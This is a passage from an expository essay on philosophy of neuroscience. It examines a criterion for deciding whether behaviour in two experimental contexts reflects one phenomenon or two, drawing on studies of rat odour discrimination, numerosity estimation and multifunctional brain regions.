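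The matching requirement also helps here. A scan may show the same region active in both contexts even though its neurons fire in bursts in one and steadily in the other. Calling the region "active" in both would then hide a possible difference in activities. But a neuron that fires somewhat faster in one context may be doing the same thing in another mode, like the dryer's fan at a higher speed.

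Combining results from different contexts is riskier still. Baumgartner and Casini describe an abstract system in which a part passes all the tests of the 2021 account without carrying influence from the input to the output. In a worm version of their example, a tap also activates a second route to the muscles, separate from a neuron N, and the worm can be in any of three states.

| State | Does a tap change N? | Does N affect whether the worm backs up? |
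|---|---|---|
| A | No, N is active anyway | Yes, but the second route must also be active |
| B | No, N stays silent | Yes, N alone is enough |
| C | Yes, N becomes active | No, only the second route matters |

Silencing N in state A stops a tapped worm from backing up. Stimulating N in state B makes the worm back up. Tapping the worm in state C activates N, and the worm backs up. All three experiments succeed, and N's activity matches across them. Yet a tap doesn't make the worm back up through N in any of the three states.

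Baumgartner and Casini's remedy is to keep the state constant, block the second route and check whether the tap still makes a difference. The example shows why researchers comparing contexts should not use a lesion study from one context to interpret a recording from another. They need evidence from disabling or stimulating the part in each context.

### When recordings find no difference

Recordings may also look the same in both contexts. This supports a single mechanism only to the extent that the experiment could have detected a difference, which depends partly on the instrument's resolution. Suppose a brain region contains two intermingled, equally sized groups of neurons. In one context, neurons in the first group fire 20 times a second and those in the second fire 5 times. In the other context, the rates are reversed. The average is 12.5 in both, so an instrument that measures only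 the region's average activity will find no difference.

Resolution in time matters too. Two regions might act in one order in the first context and in the opposite order in the second, so the components would be the same but their organisation would differ. A scanner that measures blood flow, which changes over seconds, could miss a reversal that takes place within a few hundredths of a second.

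The other limit is **statistical power**, the probability that a study will detect a difference of a given size if one exists. Suppose 20 people do a task in both contexts, and the true average difference in one region's activity is half the standard deviation of the individual differences. A standard test at the 5% level would detect this about 56% of the time. If the researchers tested 100 regions and tightened the threshold to allow for the number of tests, the chance of detecting the difference in that region would fall to about 6%. A brain map without any significant differences would then be only weak evidence that the contexts use the same parts.

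A confidence interval is more informative than a statement that a difference was not significant. With 20 people, the 95% interval around an observed difference of zero extends almost half a standard deviation in each direction. With 100 people, it extends about a fifth. Researchers can decide in advance how large a difference would matter and then see whether the interval excludes it. But the interval applies only to what they measured, so a narrow interval around zero for a region's average activity would not rule out the two groups of neurons that swap firing rates.

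Researchers can check whether the scanner would miss such a difference by including a comparison in which they already know that the parts differ. For example, finer recordings may have shown that two other tasks use different neurons in the same region. If the scanner cannot tell those tasks apart, its failure to distinguish the two contexts is no evidence that they use the same neurons. If it can, the null result is stronger evidence against a difference between the contexts, at least one of a similar kind and size.

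## A criterion for splitting or lumping phenomena

Researchers who have good recordings from two contexts, and know which parts contribute to the behaviour in each, still need a rule for deciding whether they have found one phenomenon or two. *On the role of contextual factors in cognitive neuroscience experiments* (Wajnerman-Paz and Rojas-Líbano, 2022) proposes such a rule, the "mechanistic phenomenon" or **MP criterion**.

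### The rule and its four cases

The criterion applies when changing the context from C1 to C2 alters how a supposed phenomenon shows itself, for example how quickly people answer. The two contexts then produce different kinds of phenomena if and only if the components at work, their activities or their organisation (CAOs) differ between C1 and C2.

To use the rule, researchers vary the context and check whether behaviour changes. If it does, they record from the nervous system in each context and compare the CAOs. If the CAOs match, they keep a single phenomenon and treat the context as modifying it. If the CAOs differ, they split the phenomenon in two.

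In the facial feedback dispute, Noah and colleagues took only the first step. The next would be to record from people as they rate cartoons with and without the camera. Observed and unobserved facial feedback would be one phenomenon if the same parts did the same things in both conditions, and two if judging in front of the camera used other parts.

The hair dryer can illustrate all four combinations of behaviour and CAOs.

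| Behaviour in the two contexts | CAOs | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | One phenomenon, which the context modifies | A dryer at two fan speeds |
| Different | Different | Two phenomena | A dryer with the coil on and with the coil off |
| Same | Different | One phenomenon, multiply realised | A wire coil and a ceramic plate that heat the air equally |
| Same | Same | One phenomenon | The same dryer at the same setting in two rooms |

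The criterion covers only the two rows in which behaviour differs. When behaviour stays the same but the CAOs differ, Wajnerman-Paz and Rojas-Líbano treat the case as **multiple realisation**, the philosophers' term for a single phenomenon that can come about in more than one way.

Whether researchers find multiple realisation depends on how much behaviour they measure. A child might work out 4 + 3 by counting on her fingers at home and by remembering the answer at school. If a researcher records only whether she is right, her recorded behaviour is the same in both places, so there is one phenomenon with two mechanisms. If the researcher also times her, she will probably be slower at home, and there are then two phenomena by this criterion. The first conclusion was provisional because an extra measurement could change it even though the child did nothing different.

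### Differences in kind

Wajnerman-Paz and Rojas-Líbano argue that only differences in the *kind* of component, activity or organisation count. If the criterion were read literally, so that any difference counted, it would split almost everything, because neural activity varies from trial to trial even when the task stays the same. For example, a neuron that fires faster whenever a light appears produces a slightly different pattern of spikes each time. If the relevant kind of activity is "firing faster", all these patterns belong to it.

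This answer also resolves an apparent contradiction. They write that researchers should not split a phenomenon if they detect no variation in the mechanism, but need not split it if they do detect one. That sounds like a one-way rule, in which a variation is necessary for a split but not sufficient, whereas "if and only if" works in both directions. The two statements are consistent if "variation" means any physiological difference and the criterion counts only differences in kind. Let B stand for "the behaviour differs", K for "the CAOs differ in kind" and P for "the phenomena differ". The criterion is then:

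If B, then (P if and only if K)

Multiple realisation adds that if the behaviour does not differ, neither does the phenomenon. Together they give:

P if and only if (B and K)

The rule is now consistent, but its results depend heavily on how researchers define the kinds, which is hard to do. The advice about finding no variation is too strong, because recordings often miss real differences.

Wajnerman-Paz and Rojas-Líbano add that the change in CAOs must *produce* the change in behaviour. They accept that recordings can pick up mere correlates, yet they rely mainly on top-down experiments to apply their criterion. Those experiments can suggest a split, but justifying one also requires bottom-up evidence about which parts matter.

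### Colours, kicks and hammers

Their first case comes from research on concepts. On the grounded view, people think about things partly with the same capacities they use to see, hear and handle them. On the amodal view, they use a single capacity that does not depend on the senses. Switching costs fit both views, so Wajnerman-Paz and Rojas-Líbano turn to brain imaging.

In 1995, Martin and colleagues found that retrieving the name of an object's typical colour produced activity near a region that responds when people see colours. Hauk and colleagues reported in 2004 that the word "kick" activated the part of the motor system that represents the leg. In 2015, Smith and Goodale found that pictures of graspable objects activated the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch. Chao and Martin's 2000 study linked naming a picture of a hammer to knowledge of how to handle one. If thinking about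 different modalities uses different parts of the brain, the criterion splits such thinking into several phenomena. Judging that a blender is loud and judging that cranberries are tart would then use different capacities.

The recordings support this split only weakly. Someone who reads "kick" might understand the word first and then imagine the movement, in which case the leg area would be active without contributing to understanding. The scans are therefore compatible with the amodal view. The studies also don't compare the two contexts that produced the switching delay. Naming colours, reading verbs and naming tools differ in many ways besides modality, and Pecher and colleagues used none of these tasks to measure the delay.

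For a better test, researchers could scan people while they verify sounds and tastes in that task, then disrupt a brain region that was active only for sounds. If people became slower or less accurate at verifying sounds but not tastes, that would be good reason to think the two judgements depend on different parts of the brain.

### Estimating number by eye and by ear

The second case points towards lumping. In *Exact and approximate judgements of visual and auditory numerosity* (2006), Piazza and colleagues scanned people's brains as they estimated or counted items they saw or heard. They first distinguished the regions involved in estimating from those for counting, then compared the two senses. Estimation involved the same structure for sights and sounds, partly in the intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the top and back of each side of the brain. Wajnerman-Paz and Rojas-Líbano infer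 that if people did respond more slowly after a switch between senses, the switch would be modifying one phenomenon.

This comparison is closer to what the criterion requires, because people did the same task with both senses. But the behavioural difference is hypothetical. Wajnerman-Paz and Rojas-Líbano borrow it from the concept experiment to illustrate the reasoning, so the case doesn't fully apply the criterion.

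A larger difficulty is that the criterion splits estimation by ear from estimation by eye if the input is a tone or a dot and the output is an estimate. Craver and colleagues (2021) hold that the components of a mechanism lie causally between its input and its output. Hearing tones requires the ears and the auditory cortex, and seeing dots requires the eyes and the visual cortex, so the sensory areas would count as components and the CAOs would differ.

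Researchers can avoid this by defining the mechanism as starting only after the senses have registered the items. The phenomenon would then be "estimating how many items one has perceived" instead of "estimating how many dots or tones there were". Both descriptions are reasonable, but by choosing one, researchers decide whether there are one or two phenomena before anyone compares the recordings.

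The evidence about the intraparietal sulcus is mixed. *A generalized sense of number* describes findings that, in monkeys, some neurons there and in the prefrontal cortex represent number for both sight and sound, which supports lumping. The same researchers also found separate populations of neurons in the sulcus for items presented one after another and items presented all at once, and a third population that responded to both. An experiment that compared a sequence of tones with a single display of dots would therefore change the timing as well as the sense. A scanner might also show activity in one region even though partly different neurons were responding.

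Activity in the intraparietal sulcus doesn't show that someone is estimating. In *On the neuro-cognitive foundations of basic auditory number processing*, people had more activity in the sulcus on both sides of the brain when they merely listened to number words than when they listened to noise. *Electrophysiological Signatures of Numerosity Encoding in a Delayed Match-to-Sample Task* cites evidence that different number tasks may engage separate subregions near the sulcus. *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* reports the result in its title for the task of telling visual quantities apart, though the sulcus could still be one of several regions that contribute.

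Lumping is harder to justify than splitting under this criterion. One relevant difference in kind between the two sets of CAOs is enough to split the phenomena, so they count as the same phenomenon only if there is no such difference. Finding one shared region falls well short of showing that.

### Rats that smell the difference

The third case has the most detailed behavioural evidence. Researchers commonly use one of two tasks to test whether rats can tell two odours apart. In a **go/no-go** task, the rat pokes its nose into a port after one odour and holds back after the other. In a **two-choice** task, it pokes its nose into the left port after one odour and the right port after the other. According to the UChicago News article *Study on how rats process smell may address issue of experiment reproducibility*, laboratories using the go/no-go task concluded that rats gather information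 over time, while laboratories using the two-choice task concluded that rats take a quick sniff and leave.

One explanation was that the tasks call for different strategies. A rat in the two-choice task can earn a reward on every trial, so it may benefit from answering quickly and accepting a few errors. In the go/no-go task, only one of the odours leads to a reward, so taking more care might be worthwhile. But the laboratories had also used different species, odours and training.

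To remove these differences, Frederick, Rojas-Líbano and colleagues (2011), in *Rat Behavior in Go/No-Go and Two-Alternative Choice Odor Discrimination*, trained 24 rats in the same way until the final stage, then assigned 12 to each task. They measured how long each rat kept its nose in the odour port and, separately, how long it took to reach a response port after leaving. Sampling time did not differ between the tasks. It also didn't change with the interval between trials, although a rat trying to maximise its rate of reward should have adjusted to that interval. Rats could be very accurate after about 0.3 seconds of odour, but they sampled for at least that long on more than 90% of trials.

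Rats in the go/no-go task did respond sooner after leaving the odour port than rats in the two-choice task when the interval between trials was fixed at 7 seconds. Sixteen of the rats then did their task at intervals of 3, 5, 9 and 11 seconds, and the difference was not statistically significant at any of them. The team suggested that the smaller number of rats might have hidden a real difference, or that rats need more practice to respond quickly in the two-choice task.

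Other results also depended on the experimenters' settings. Go/no-go rats started their trials sooner at the shorter intervals, but the difference was not significant at 11 seconds. Frederick and colleagues noted that a laboratory using only 3-second intervals might conclude that the tasks are essentially different, while one using 11-second intervals might conclude that they are nearly the same.

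The recordings came from a later study. Electrodes in the brain's olfactory areas pick up the **local field potential**, the combined electrical activity of many nearby cells, which often rises and falls rhythmically. *Gamma and Beta Oscillations Define a Sequence of Neurocognitive Modes* (2016), by Frederick, Brown and colleagues, distinguishes gamma rhythms, at 40 to 110 cycles per second, from beta rhythms, at 15 to 35. Gamma reflects a local network in the olfactory bulb, the first part of the brain to receive signals from the nose, while beta reflects a network that extends across the olfactory system.

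Earlier work had suggested that two-choice tasks rely on gamma rhythms and go/no-go tasks more on beta rhythms. If so, the criterion would split them into two phenomena. But the 2016 study found both rhythms in both tasks, with gamma dominating for the first two to four inhalations and beta later. Wajnerman-Paz and Rojas-Líbano conclude that the different response times are two manifestations of a single phenomenon.

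The recordings don't fully support that conclusion. The sequence of gamma and beta rhythms occurs while the rat is smelling the odour, but the difference in response time arises after it has taken its nose out. Together with the equal sampling times, the rhythms are good evidence that rats identify odours in much the same way in both tasks. They don't show what happens between leaving the odour and responding. The control of movement may well differ in that period, since only the two-choice rat has to select left or right.

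Other studies support the claim that both tasks involve both rhythms. Kay and Beshel (2010), in *A Beta Oscillation Network in the Rat Olfactory System*, had already found beta in a two-choice task in which gamma dominated the olfactory bulb. In people, *Gamma and beta oscillatory signatures of the human olfactory bulb* reports gamma between 200 and 300 milliseconds, followed by slower gamma and fast beta until about 500 milliseconds. It interprets the two rhythms as a continuum of processing instead of separate modes for different tasks, but cautions that this view comes from work on rodents. Both rhythms returned between 600 and 1,000 milliseconds, so the order in people may be less simple than gamma followed by beta.

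The review *Beta and gamma oscillatory activities associated with olfactory memory tasks* argues that whether strong beta rhythms appear depends on the behavioural context and the strategy the task requires. *Smell-induced gamma oscillations in human olfactory cortex are required for accurate perception* also notes that rhythms in rodents differ with the task and its difficulty. If a task only makes beta stronger or weaker, this looks like one mechanism in two modes, but if it removes beta altogether, this looks more like a difference in kind, because beta depends on connections that gamma doesn't need. When researchers cut the olfactory bulb's input from the rest of the brain, beta disappeared and gamma remained.

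### When a change of context counts as deprivation

Wajnerman-Paz and Rojas-Líbano classify some changes of context as deprivation experiments, meaning that the change prevents the phenomenon. But when researchers replace dots with tones, people still estimate how many there are. On the MP criterion, this change prevented the original phenomenon only if the CAOs differ. If the CAOs are the same, the original phenomenon still occurred, and the researchers have run another activation experiment.

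Researchers therefore can't tell which type of experiment they ran until they have the results. This is a problem because Wajnerman-Paz and Rojas-Líbano say that deprivation experiments *test* the boundaries of a phenomenon, rather than using "deprivation" only as a name for one possible result. Researchers can't call an experiment a deprivation experiment until they have used the MP criterion to decide where the boundary lies. It would be clearer to describe the procedure as two activation experiments, one in each context, followed by a comparison. Researchers could then plan it without assuming the answer, and would have the same evidence.

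Using the list of CAOs involves a similar circle. A part belongs to a mechanism only in relation to some phenomenon, so researchers must describe the phenomenon before they can decide which parts to compare, yet they are supposed to use the comparison to check that description. They can escape the circle by starting with a provisional description and revising it, as scientists often do. In the number experiment, however, revision could lead to either of two descriptions, depending on whether the mechanism includes the senses.

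### How scientists reason and how they should

Wajnerman-Paz and Rojas-Líbano claim that experimenters already reason according to the MP criterion and that it is the right way to tell phenomena apart. Their cases give the first claim some support, since researchers who favour grounded cognition do treat activity in different regions as evidence of different capacities. But three cases chosen to illustrate a rule cannot show how often experimenters follow it, and Rojas-Líbano was one of the two lead authors on the 2011 rat study.

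Scientists also draw such conclusions without recording from the brain. The 2011 study concluded from timing alone that rats need the same amount of time to discriminate odours in the two tasks, and left the neural question for later. Psychologists who use state-trace analysis argue from behaviour alone about how many variables underlie it. A fairer test of the descriptive claim would measure how often researchers' verdicts depended on CAOs in a large sample of published comparisons between contexts, selected without knowing their conclusions.

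Even if nearly every scientist followed the rule, that wouldn't show that they should. Avoiding lumping and splitting errors doesn't justify the rule either, because Wajnerman-Paz and Rojas-Líbano define both errors in terms of CAOs. Their better argument is that splitting phenomena in this way can lead researchers to other differences between them, such as how reliable each capacity is.

Researchers could test this argument by comparing pairs of contexts that the criterion splits with pairs that it lumps, using measures of behaviour that weren't used to apply the criterion. If behaviour differed more within the split pairs, the criterion would be picking out something useful; otherwise, it would be hard to see what researchers gained by splitting them.

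Whether a split is useful also depends on what a researcher wants to know. Someone trying to restore an ability after brain damage needs to know whether it depends on different parts of the brain in different contexts, but a researcher who only wants to predict how fast people will respond may do just as well with one theory if a single equation fits both contexts.

The MP criterion is least persuasive when behaviour differs only slightly. If the ceramic plate makes the air half a degree warmer than the wire coil does, the criterion gives two phenomena, provided that the change is "significant". Wajnerman-Paz and Rojas-Líbano give no threshold for significance. It would be at least as natural to say that both dryers produce a stream of warm air, at slightly different temperatures and by different means, but the criterion does not allow that description.

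## Mechanisms that do more than one job

Under the MP criterion, researchers lump two contexts together when the same components, activities and organisation (CAOs) are at work in both. Multifunctional mechanisms seem to undermine that step. The objection runs:

1. One mechanism can produce different phenomena in different contexts.
2. Researchers who find the same mechanism at work in two contexts may therefore be looking at two phenomena.
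3. So finding the same mechanism in both contexts does not show that the phenomenon is the same.

The philosopher Colin Klein gave the example of a piston in a truck engine in 2012, and de Wit and Matheson (2022) take it up in *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience*. The piston usually compresses fuel and air until the mixture detonates, then passes the power to the crankshaft. If the truck has an engine brake and the driver switches it on, the same piston uses power from the wheels to compress air, which slows the truck. Someone who noticed only that the pistons were pumping in both cases might conclude that driving and braking are one phenomenon, which would be a lumping error.

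The objection applies only to conclusions that two phenomena are the same, since researchers who find different CAOs can still split the phenomenon. But the criterion is also supposed to prevent splitting errors, in which researchers treat one phenomenon as several, and it can't do that if finding the same mechanism in both cases doesn't show that the phenomenon is the same.

### Shared parts and identical parts

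Many parts of the brain seem, like the piston, to do more than one job. In a 2010 review of brain-imaging studies, Michael Anderson found that the average area of cortex takes part in at least nine kinds of task, as Burnston reports in *Getting over Atomism*. The number depends on how researchers classify tasks, but areas appear versatile under several classifications. Dividing the brain into smaller areas may reduce the overlap but does not remove it, according to de Wit and Matheson. They add that even a single neuron in the roundworm can serve sensation in one situation and movement in another.

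Anderson's work suggests two ways a mechanism could do more than one job. On the **reuse** hypothesis, different tasks use many of the same parts, but each task uses its own combination of parts or connects them in its own way. On the **holism** hypothesis, all the tasks use exactly the same parts.

Under reuse, a brain area contributes to different tasks alongside different areas, much as an orchestra's string players might play one piece with flutes and another with brass. Under holism, the whole brain contributes to each task, as if the full orchestra played both pieces. The list of areas involved is then the same for both tasks, so researchers can distinguish them only by what each area is doing.

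The MP criterion is easier to apply to reuse than to holism. A reused region may work with different partners in each context, which good enough recordings could reveal. Under holism the same parts are at work in every context, so any difference in the CAOs has to lie in how those parts behave or interact.

### Proposals for versatile regions

*The Brain's Heterogeneous Functional Landscape* (McCaffrey, 2015) compares several ways neuroscientists and philosophers have proposed to describe what a versatile brain region does. One is to divide the region further, in the hope that each piece has a single job. This has worked for some areas, such as the visual area V4, which researchers usually divide into one section for colour and another for form.

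Burnston cites recordings in which 94% of cells in MT, a visual area that researchers long described as representing motion, responded selectively to both motion and depth. Cells with similar depth preferences lie close together, but this arrangement cuts across the arrangement for motion, so the area can't be divided into one part for motion and another for depth. The depth responses also predict how animals judge depth, and stimulating the cells can alter those judgements, so the responses are unlikely to be a by-product of seeing motion.

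Cathy Price and Karl Friston proposed in 2005 that a brain region can have many functions under one description and a single function under a more abstract one. On their view, neuroscientists should look for an abstract description that covers everything the region does. For example, one group found that skilled action and speech involve strongly overlapping parts of the brain, and suggested that those parts produce complex learned movements, which both abilities require.

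The description may become too abstract to be useful. "Processing visual information" covers both of MT's jobs, but also those of many other areas. De Wit and Matheson make the same complaint about proposals such as the idea that the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory and navigation, constructs scenes. They also argue that no abstract description can be final, because a region might support behaviour that nobody has studied yet. This argument is weaker, since future evidence could overturn any scientific generalisation.

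Even a good abstract description would not answer the objection, because it describes what a part contributes, while the phenomenon is what the whole person or animal does. The description "compresses gas" fits a truck's piston during both driving and braking, but the truck speeds up in one case and slows down in the other. Likewise, speaking and using a hammer are different activities even if one brain region produces complex learned movements in both.

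Klein proposes describing what a brain region does relative to the network it is working in, instead of giving it a single description. The same region may do different things in different networks. This makes the description more specific, but neuroscientists can no longer infer what a region is doing just from seeing that it is active.

McCaffrey argues that neither Price and Friston's approach nor Klein's works for all brain areas. He proposes a "functional heterogeneity hypothesis", according to which brain areas, like genes and organs, are multifunctional in different ways, and each kind needs its own mapping strategy. An area might contain specialised subareas, do the same thing in several networks, or do different things in different networks. The visual areas V4 and MT illustrate why one strategy is unlikely to suit every area.

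*Poetic justice* (Hensel, 2015) replies that there was little to reconcile, because Klein misrepresented Price and Friston, and McCaffrey then misconstrued Klein. It also disputes that each strategy uncovers its own kind of multifunctionality. But the three possibilities remain distinct whoever is right about the earlier papers, and researchers who see one region active in two contexts need to know which one applies. For example, if the region has specialised subregions, its activity may look the same in both contexts only because the recording is too coarse to separate them.

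### Keeping the mechanism while its CAOs change

Wajnerman-Paz and Rojas-Líbano accept that a mechanism can have several functions. They reply that the MP criterion compares CAOs, and that a mechanism can stay the same when its CAOs change. They take this idea about mechanisms from Arnon Levy and William Bechtel, who hold that mechanisms can gain or lose parts and change their organisation over time. On this view, the same mechanism can operate in two contexts while different CAOs produce different phenomena.

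This answers the objection as stated. Whether a piston drives the truck or slows it depends on the ignition system and the timing of the valves. The engine is therefore organised differently for driving and for braking, so the criterion separates them into two mechanisms without implying that the truck has two engines.

Wajnerman-Paz and Rojas-Líbano largely leave open how far the CAOs can change before there are two mechanisms, though they are inclined to say that a mechanism remains the same if its components do, and that mostly separate sets of components make separate mechanisms. They can't use a shared phenomenon to unite the different CAOs, because their own criterion already separates the phenomena.

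Other philosophers would say the truck has two overlapping mechanisms, one for driving and one for braking, because they hold that a mechanism is always the mechanism *for* a particular phenomenon. If they are right, the first step of the objection is false. The MP criterion gives the same result for the phenomena under either description.

But the objection is stronger if the same *CAOs* can produce different phenomena, because then finding the same CAOs in two contexts doesn't show that the phenomenon is the same. Separating a mechanism from its CAOs doesn't answer this, so Wajnerman-Paz and Rojas-Líbano have to show that whenever the phenomena differ, some component, activity or organisational property differs too.

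### Four cases in the brain

The dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain, contributes both to learning from rewards and to voluntary movement. Researchers think it supports learning by detecting when rewards are better or worse than expected, and movement by lifting the inhibition that holds an action back. Wajnerman-Paz and Rojas-Líbano suggest that these are different activities of the same components, and that this difference may be enough to treat learning and movement as separate phenomena.

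The striatum is the least convincing of their cases. "Detecting an error" and "opening a gate" describe what it achieves, and both labels could fit the same pattern of firing. To show that the activities differ, researchers would have to compare the same cells during learning and during movement. They would also have to separate learning from movement, which is difficult because an animal that is learning to earn a reward is usually moving to get it.

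Leutgeb and colleagues argued in 2005 that a single population of hippocampal cells in rats does two jobs by using two codes. Which cells fire indicates where the rat is, and how fast they fire reflects features of the surroundings. Suppose that cells A and B fire whenever a rat is in the north corner of a box. With white walls, A fires 10 times a second and B fires 4 times. With black walls, A fires 3 times a second and B fires 9 times. A researcher could then work out the rat's position from which cells are active and the colour of the walls from their rates.

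Wajnerman-Paz and Rojas-Líbano treat the codes as different kinds of activity, which would separate navigation from remembering an event. But the same spikes can carry both codes at once. A rat that needs to know its position and one that needs to remember the walls might have identical hippocampal activity, if other parts of the brain used the identity of the active cells in the first case and their firing rates in the second. The difference in CAOs would then lie in those other parts, and recording only from the hippocampus would miss it.

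The third case concerns the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. In 2001, Freedman and colleagues trained monkeys to sort pictures into cats and dogs. Many prefrontal neurons came to respond differently to cats and dogs, even when a cat and a dog looked much alike. The researchers then trained one of the monkeys to sort the same pictures into three new categories unrelated to the difference between cats and dogs. Afterwards, the neurons' responses followed the new categories and no longer distinguished cats from dogs.

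Wajnerman-Paz and Rojas-Líbano argue that the population used the same coding scheme in both tasks but encoded different properties, so it performed a different operation in each. The recordings support this well, because the pictures stayed the same while the responses to them changed. However, they came from one monkey that was retrained between the two tasks, and this learning may have altered the connections between its neurons. The mechanism itself may therefore have been modified for the second task, rather than switching between operations while staying the same.

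The last case is **multiplexing**, in which the meaning of a cell's spikes depends on rhythms in the local field potential around it. Burnston explains this with an abstract example that Watrous and colleagues published in 2015. A cell fires at the same rate for light and dark stimuli, so measuring only its firing rate would reveal no difference between them. In one scheme, its response to dark stimuli is tied to a slow rhythm and its response to light ones to a faster rhythm. In another, both rhythms affect both responses, but the cell fires at the peak of each wave for dark stimuli and at the trough for light ones.

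Canolty and colleagues reported a real example in 2012. They recorded from cells in the motor cortex of monkeys as the animals either reached for a target or moved a computer cursor by controlling their own brain activity. The same cells contributed to both tasks, but a cell's firing was related to the background beta rhythm differently in each. These patterns reappeared whenever the monkeys repeated a task, and the difference between tasks was especially large across the whole population of cells.

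This is the best evidence of the four for Wajnerman-Paz and Rojas-Líbano's reply. The components were the same, the tasks were different, and the researchers measured a change in how two kinds of activity related to each other. The evidence is still correlational, as Burnston acknowledges is true of most research on multiplexing.

### When the recordings match

Wajnerman-Paz and Rojas-Líbano make a stronger claim than these cases require. They hold that if a population uses the same coding scheme for completely different kinds of stimuli, it performs a different operation even if its physiological activity is the same. But the MP criterion was meant to let researchers use recordings from the nervous system to settle questions they could not settle from behaviour. If two identical recordings can count as different activities, researchers can no longer settle those questions from recordings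 alone.

A hair dryer can dry hair or soften the glue on a price label. Most people would call these different jobs, but at the same setting, the dryer's fan, coil and current are the same in both cases. Only what the air meets is different, so someone who studied the dryer alone would find no reason to treat the two jobs as different phenomena.

A strict answer would count only what happens inside the nervous system as part of the CAOs. Recordings could then show, at least in principle, whether there is one mechanism or several, but the stronger version of the objection would succeed wherever the same activity served different purposes. If the CAOs also include the relation between the activity and the stimuli, the criterion can assign these cases to different mechanisms. But the experimenter usually chose the stimuli, and often created the second context by changing them. The design of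 the experiment would then imply different mechanisms before anyone recorded anything.

This is also a problem for Wajnerman-Paz and Rojas-Líbano's example of lumping. They treated estimating the number of dots and estimating the number of tones as a single phenomenon because both involve the same brain structure. But if using one coding scheme for different kinds of stimuli counts as different operations, these could well be two phenomena. Wajnerman-Paz and Rojas-Líbano could reply that the structure encodes number in both cases, so the kind of information is the same. The recordings, however, don't show whether that information should be described so broadly.

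The monkey experiment suggests a better rule, which is to present the same stimuli in both contexts and compare how the responses depend on them. If the neurons group the pictures by species in one context and by the new categories in the other, the recordings will show that the relation between stimulus and response has changed. Because the stimuli are the same, a change in stimuli can't explain the difference. Researchers can't use this rule to compare contexts that have no stimuli in common, such as a test with only dots and a test with only tones, unless they find some other feature to match, such as the number of items.

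### Can the criterion fail a test?

Wajnerman-Paz and Rojas-Líbano defend the criterion by appealing to the principle that there is "no difference without a difference-maker", which means that if behaviour differs between two contexts, something must account for it. They conclude that even when the components are identical, differences in how they perform their functions can explain the difference in behaviour.

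If this were always true, the criterion would be untestable. Every difference in behaviour would mean a difference in kind between the CAOs, so researchers would always split the phenomenon, and comparing the CAOs would not affect that decision. Researchers who found no difference in the brain could always say that their instruments had missed it.

But the principle guarantees only that something differs, not that it differs in kind. When a dryer changes fan speed, the difference-maker is the current through the motor, but the parts do the same things at both speeds. The difference can also lie outside the mechanism. For example, people may respond faster to a brighter light because the same process receives a stronger input.

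The criterion is therefore testable if researchers say beforehand which differences would count and where they would have to occur. Canolty and colleagues' experiment could have been such a test. Someone might have predicted that, if reaching and moving a cursor were different phenomena, the motor cells would fire at different points in the beta rhythm during the two tasks. That prediction could have failed, because the firing patterns could have turned out to be the same.

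The striatum case lacks this safeguard. The claim that the components must perform the two functions in different ways is an inference from the functions themselves, with no cited measurement that shows the difference. Using the principle this way assumes what the recordings were supposed to establish.

### Taking apart a system that changes with context

The criterion also assumes that researchers can say what each part does in each context. Some philosophers of neuroscience, including Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein, doubt that this is possible when the parts interact continually and their behaviour depends on the whole network. Burnston calls these philosophers holists. They claim that such a system resists **decomposition**, the division of a system's behaviour into the contributions of its parts. This is stronger than the holism described earlier, which is only the claim that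 the same parts are involved in different tasks.

Burnston argues that the holists have refuted only one version of decomposition, which he calls atomism. An atomist describes what each part does with little reference to the rest of the system, then combines these descriptions to explain the whole. This fails if a part's function changes with its surroundings. Burnston's alternative, **contextualism**, requires only that researchers can say what a part does in a given context, and that different parts change their functions across contexts in different ways. MT may represent motion in one context and depth in another, but neuroscientists can still distinguish it from V4, whose functions change differently.

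In one of Burnston's examples, a study by Siegel and colleagues, people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and then responded. Between the stimulus and the response, beta rhythms in the frontal and parietal areas of the brain became more closely synchronised. The strength of this synchrony predicted whether people would answer correctly, but not which direction they would choose. Like the researchers, Burnston suggests that these areas help to maintain the evidence until the response, while a visual area registers the motion and a motor area prepares the movement. The areas interact throughout, but they seem to make different contributions.

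In a second example, from memory research, people drove around a virtual town and later answered questions about which shops were closer together or which they had visited first. Watrous and colleagues found that frontal, parietal and medial temporal areas synchronised for both kinds of question, but at 1 to 4 cycles per second for distance and 7 to 10 for order. The wider networks overlapped but were not identical. This looks like reuse, and the MP criterion could split the two kinds of remembering if a change in frequency or in which areas belong to the network counts as a difference in kind.

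These studies support Burnston's claim that complexity doesn't rule out decomposition, though a role assigned to an area on the basis of a correlation is still a hypothesis. Mace (2024) objects that contextualism lacks a satisfying account of how researchers should assign functions. The objection matters because if a researcher can give a part a new function whenever the task changes, every change of task will produce a difference in the CAOs. Burnston guards against this by looking for changes of context that don't change the function. For example, MT represents depth in both moving and stationary stimuli, so a change from one to the other doesn't call for a new function.

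In *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems* (2022), Burnston adds that the shifts may have their own mechanisms, which detect the context and reorganise the system to suit it. Finding such a mechanism would help explain how a brain changes from one set of CAOs to another. It would also give researchers a reason to describe the whole arrangement as one larger mechanism, just as a dryer includes the button that turns off its coil. They could then count one mechanism or two, depending on whether they included the switch, but the CAOs producing the behaviour would still differ between contexts.

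Barack (2024), in *Context and Neural Function*, distinguishes what a part can do from what it is doing now. He discusses an experiment in which Reynolds and Berridge injected rats' nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain, with a drug that disrupts excitatory signals. Injections near the front of the region made the rats eat and drink regardless of their surroundings, and injections near the back made them behave fearfully. At many sites in between, the effect depended on whether the surroundings were quiet and home-like or noisy. Barack interprets this to mean that these sites are always able to generate either desire or dread, and that the surroundings determine which.

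This claim could become true by definition, since anything a part does in one context can be called a permanent ability to do it in that context. Barack limits the claim by allowing that some changes remove an ability altogether, as a stroke may, though a shift of attention need not. Researchers could test whether an ability has persisted by returning an animal to the first context without retraining. If the original activity comes back at once, the ability was probably there all along. For example, the monkey that learned new categories could be asked to sort cats from dogs again, to see whether the old responses returned immediately or only after more practice.

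### When the parts change with the task

De Wit and Matheson agree with Burnston that researchers should explain behaviour within a context, but they doubt that the parts stay fixed when the context changes. In their example, the relevant part is the whole hand when someone gives a high five, but individual finger segments when someone feels a soft fabric. They argue that the boundaries of functional parts in the brain may shift in the same way, without following any obvious anatomical line.

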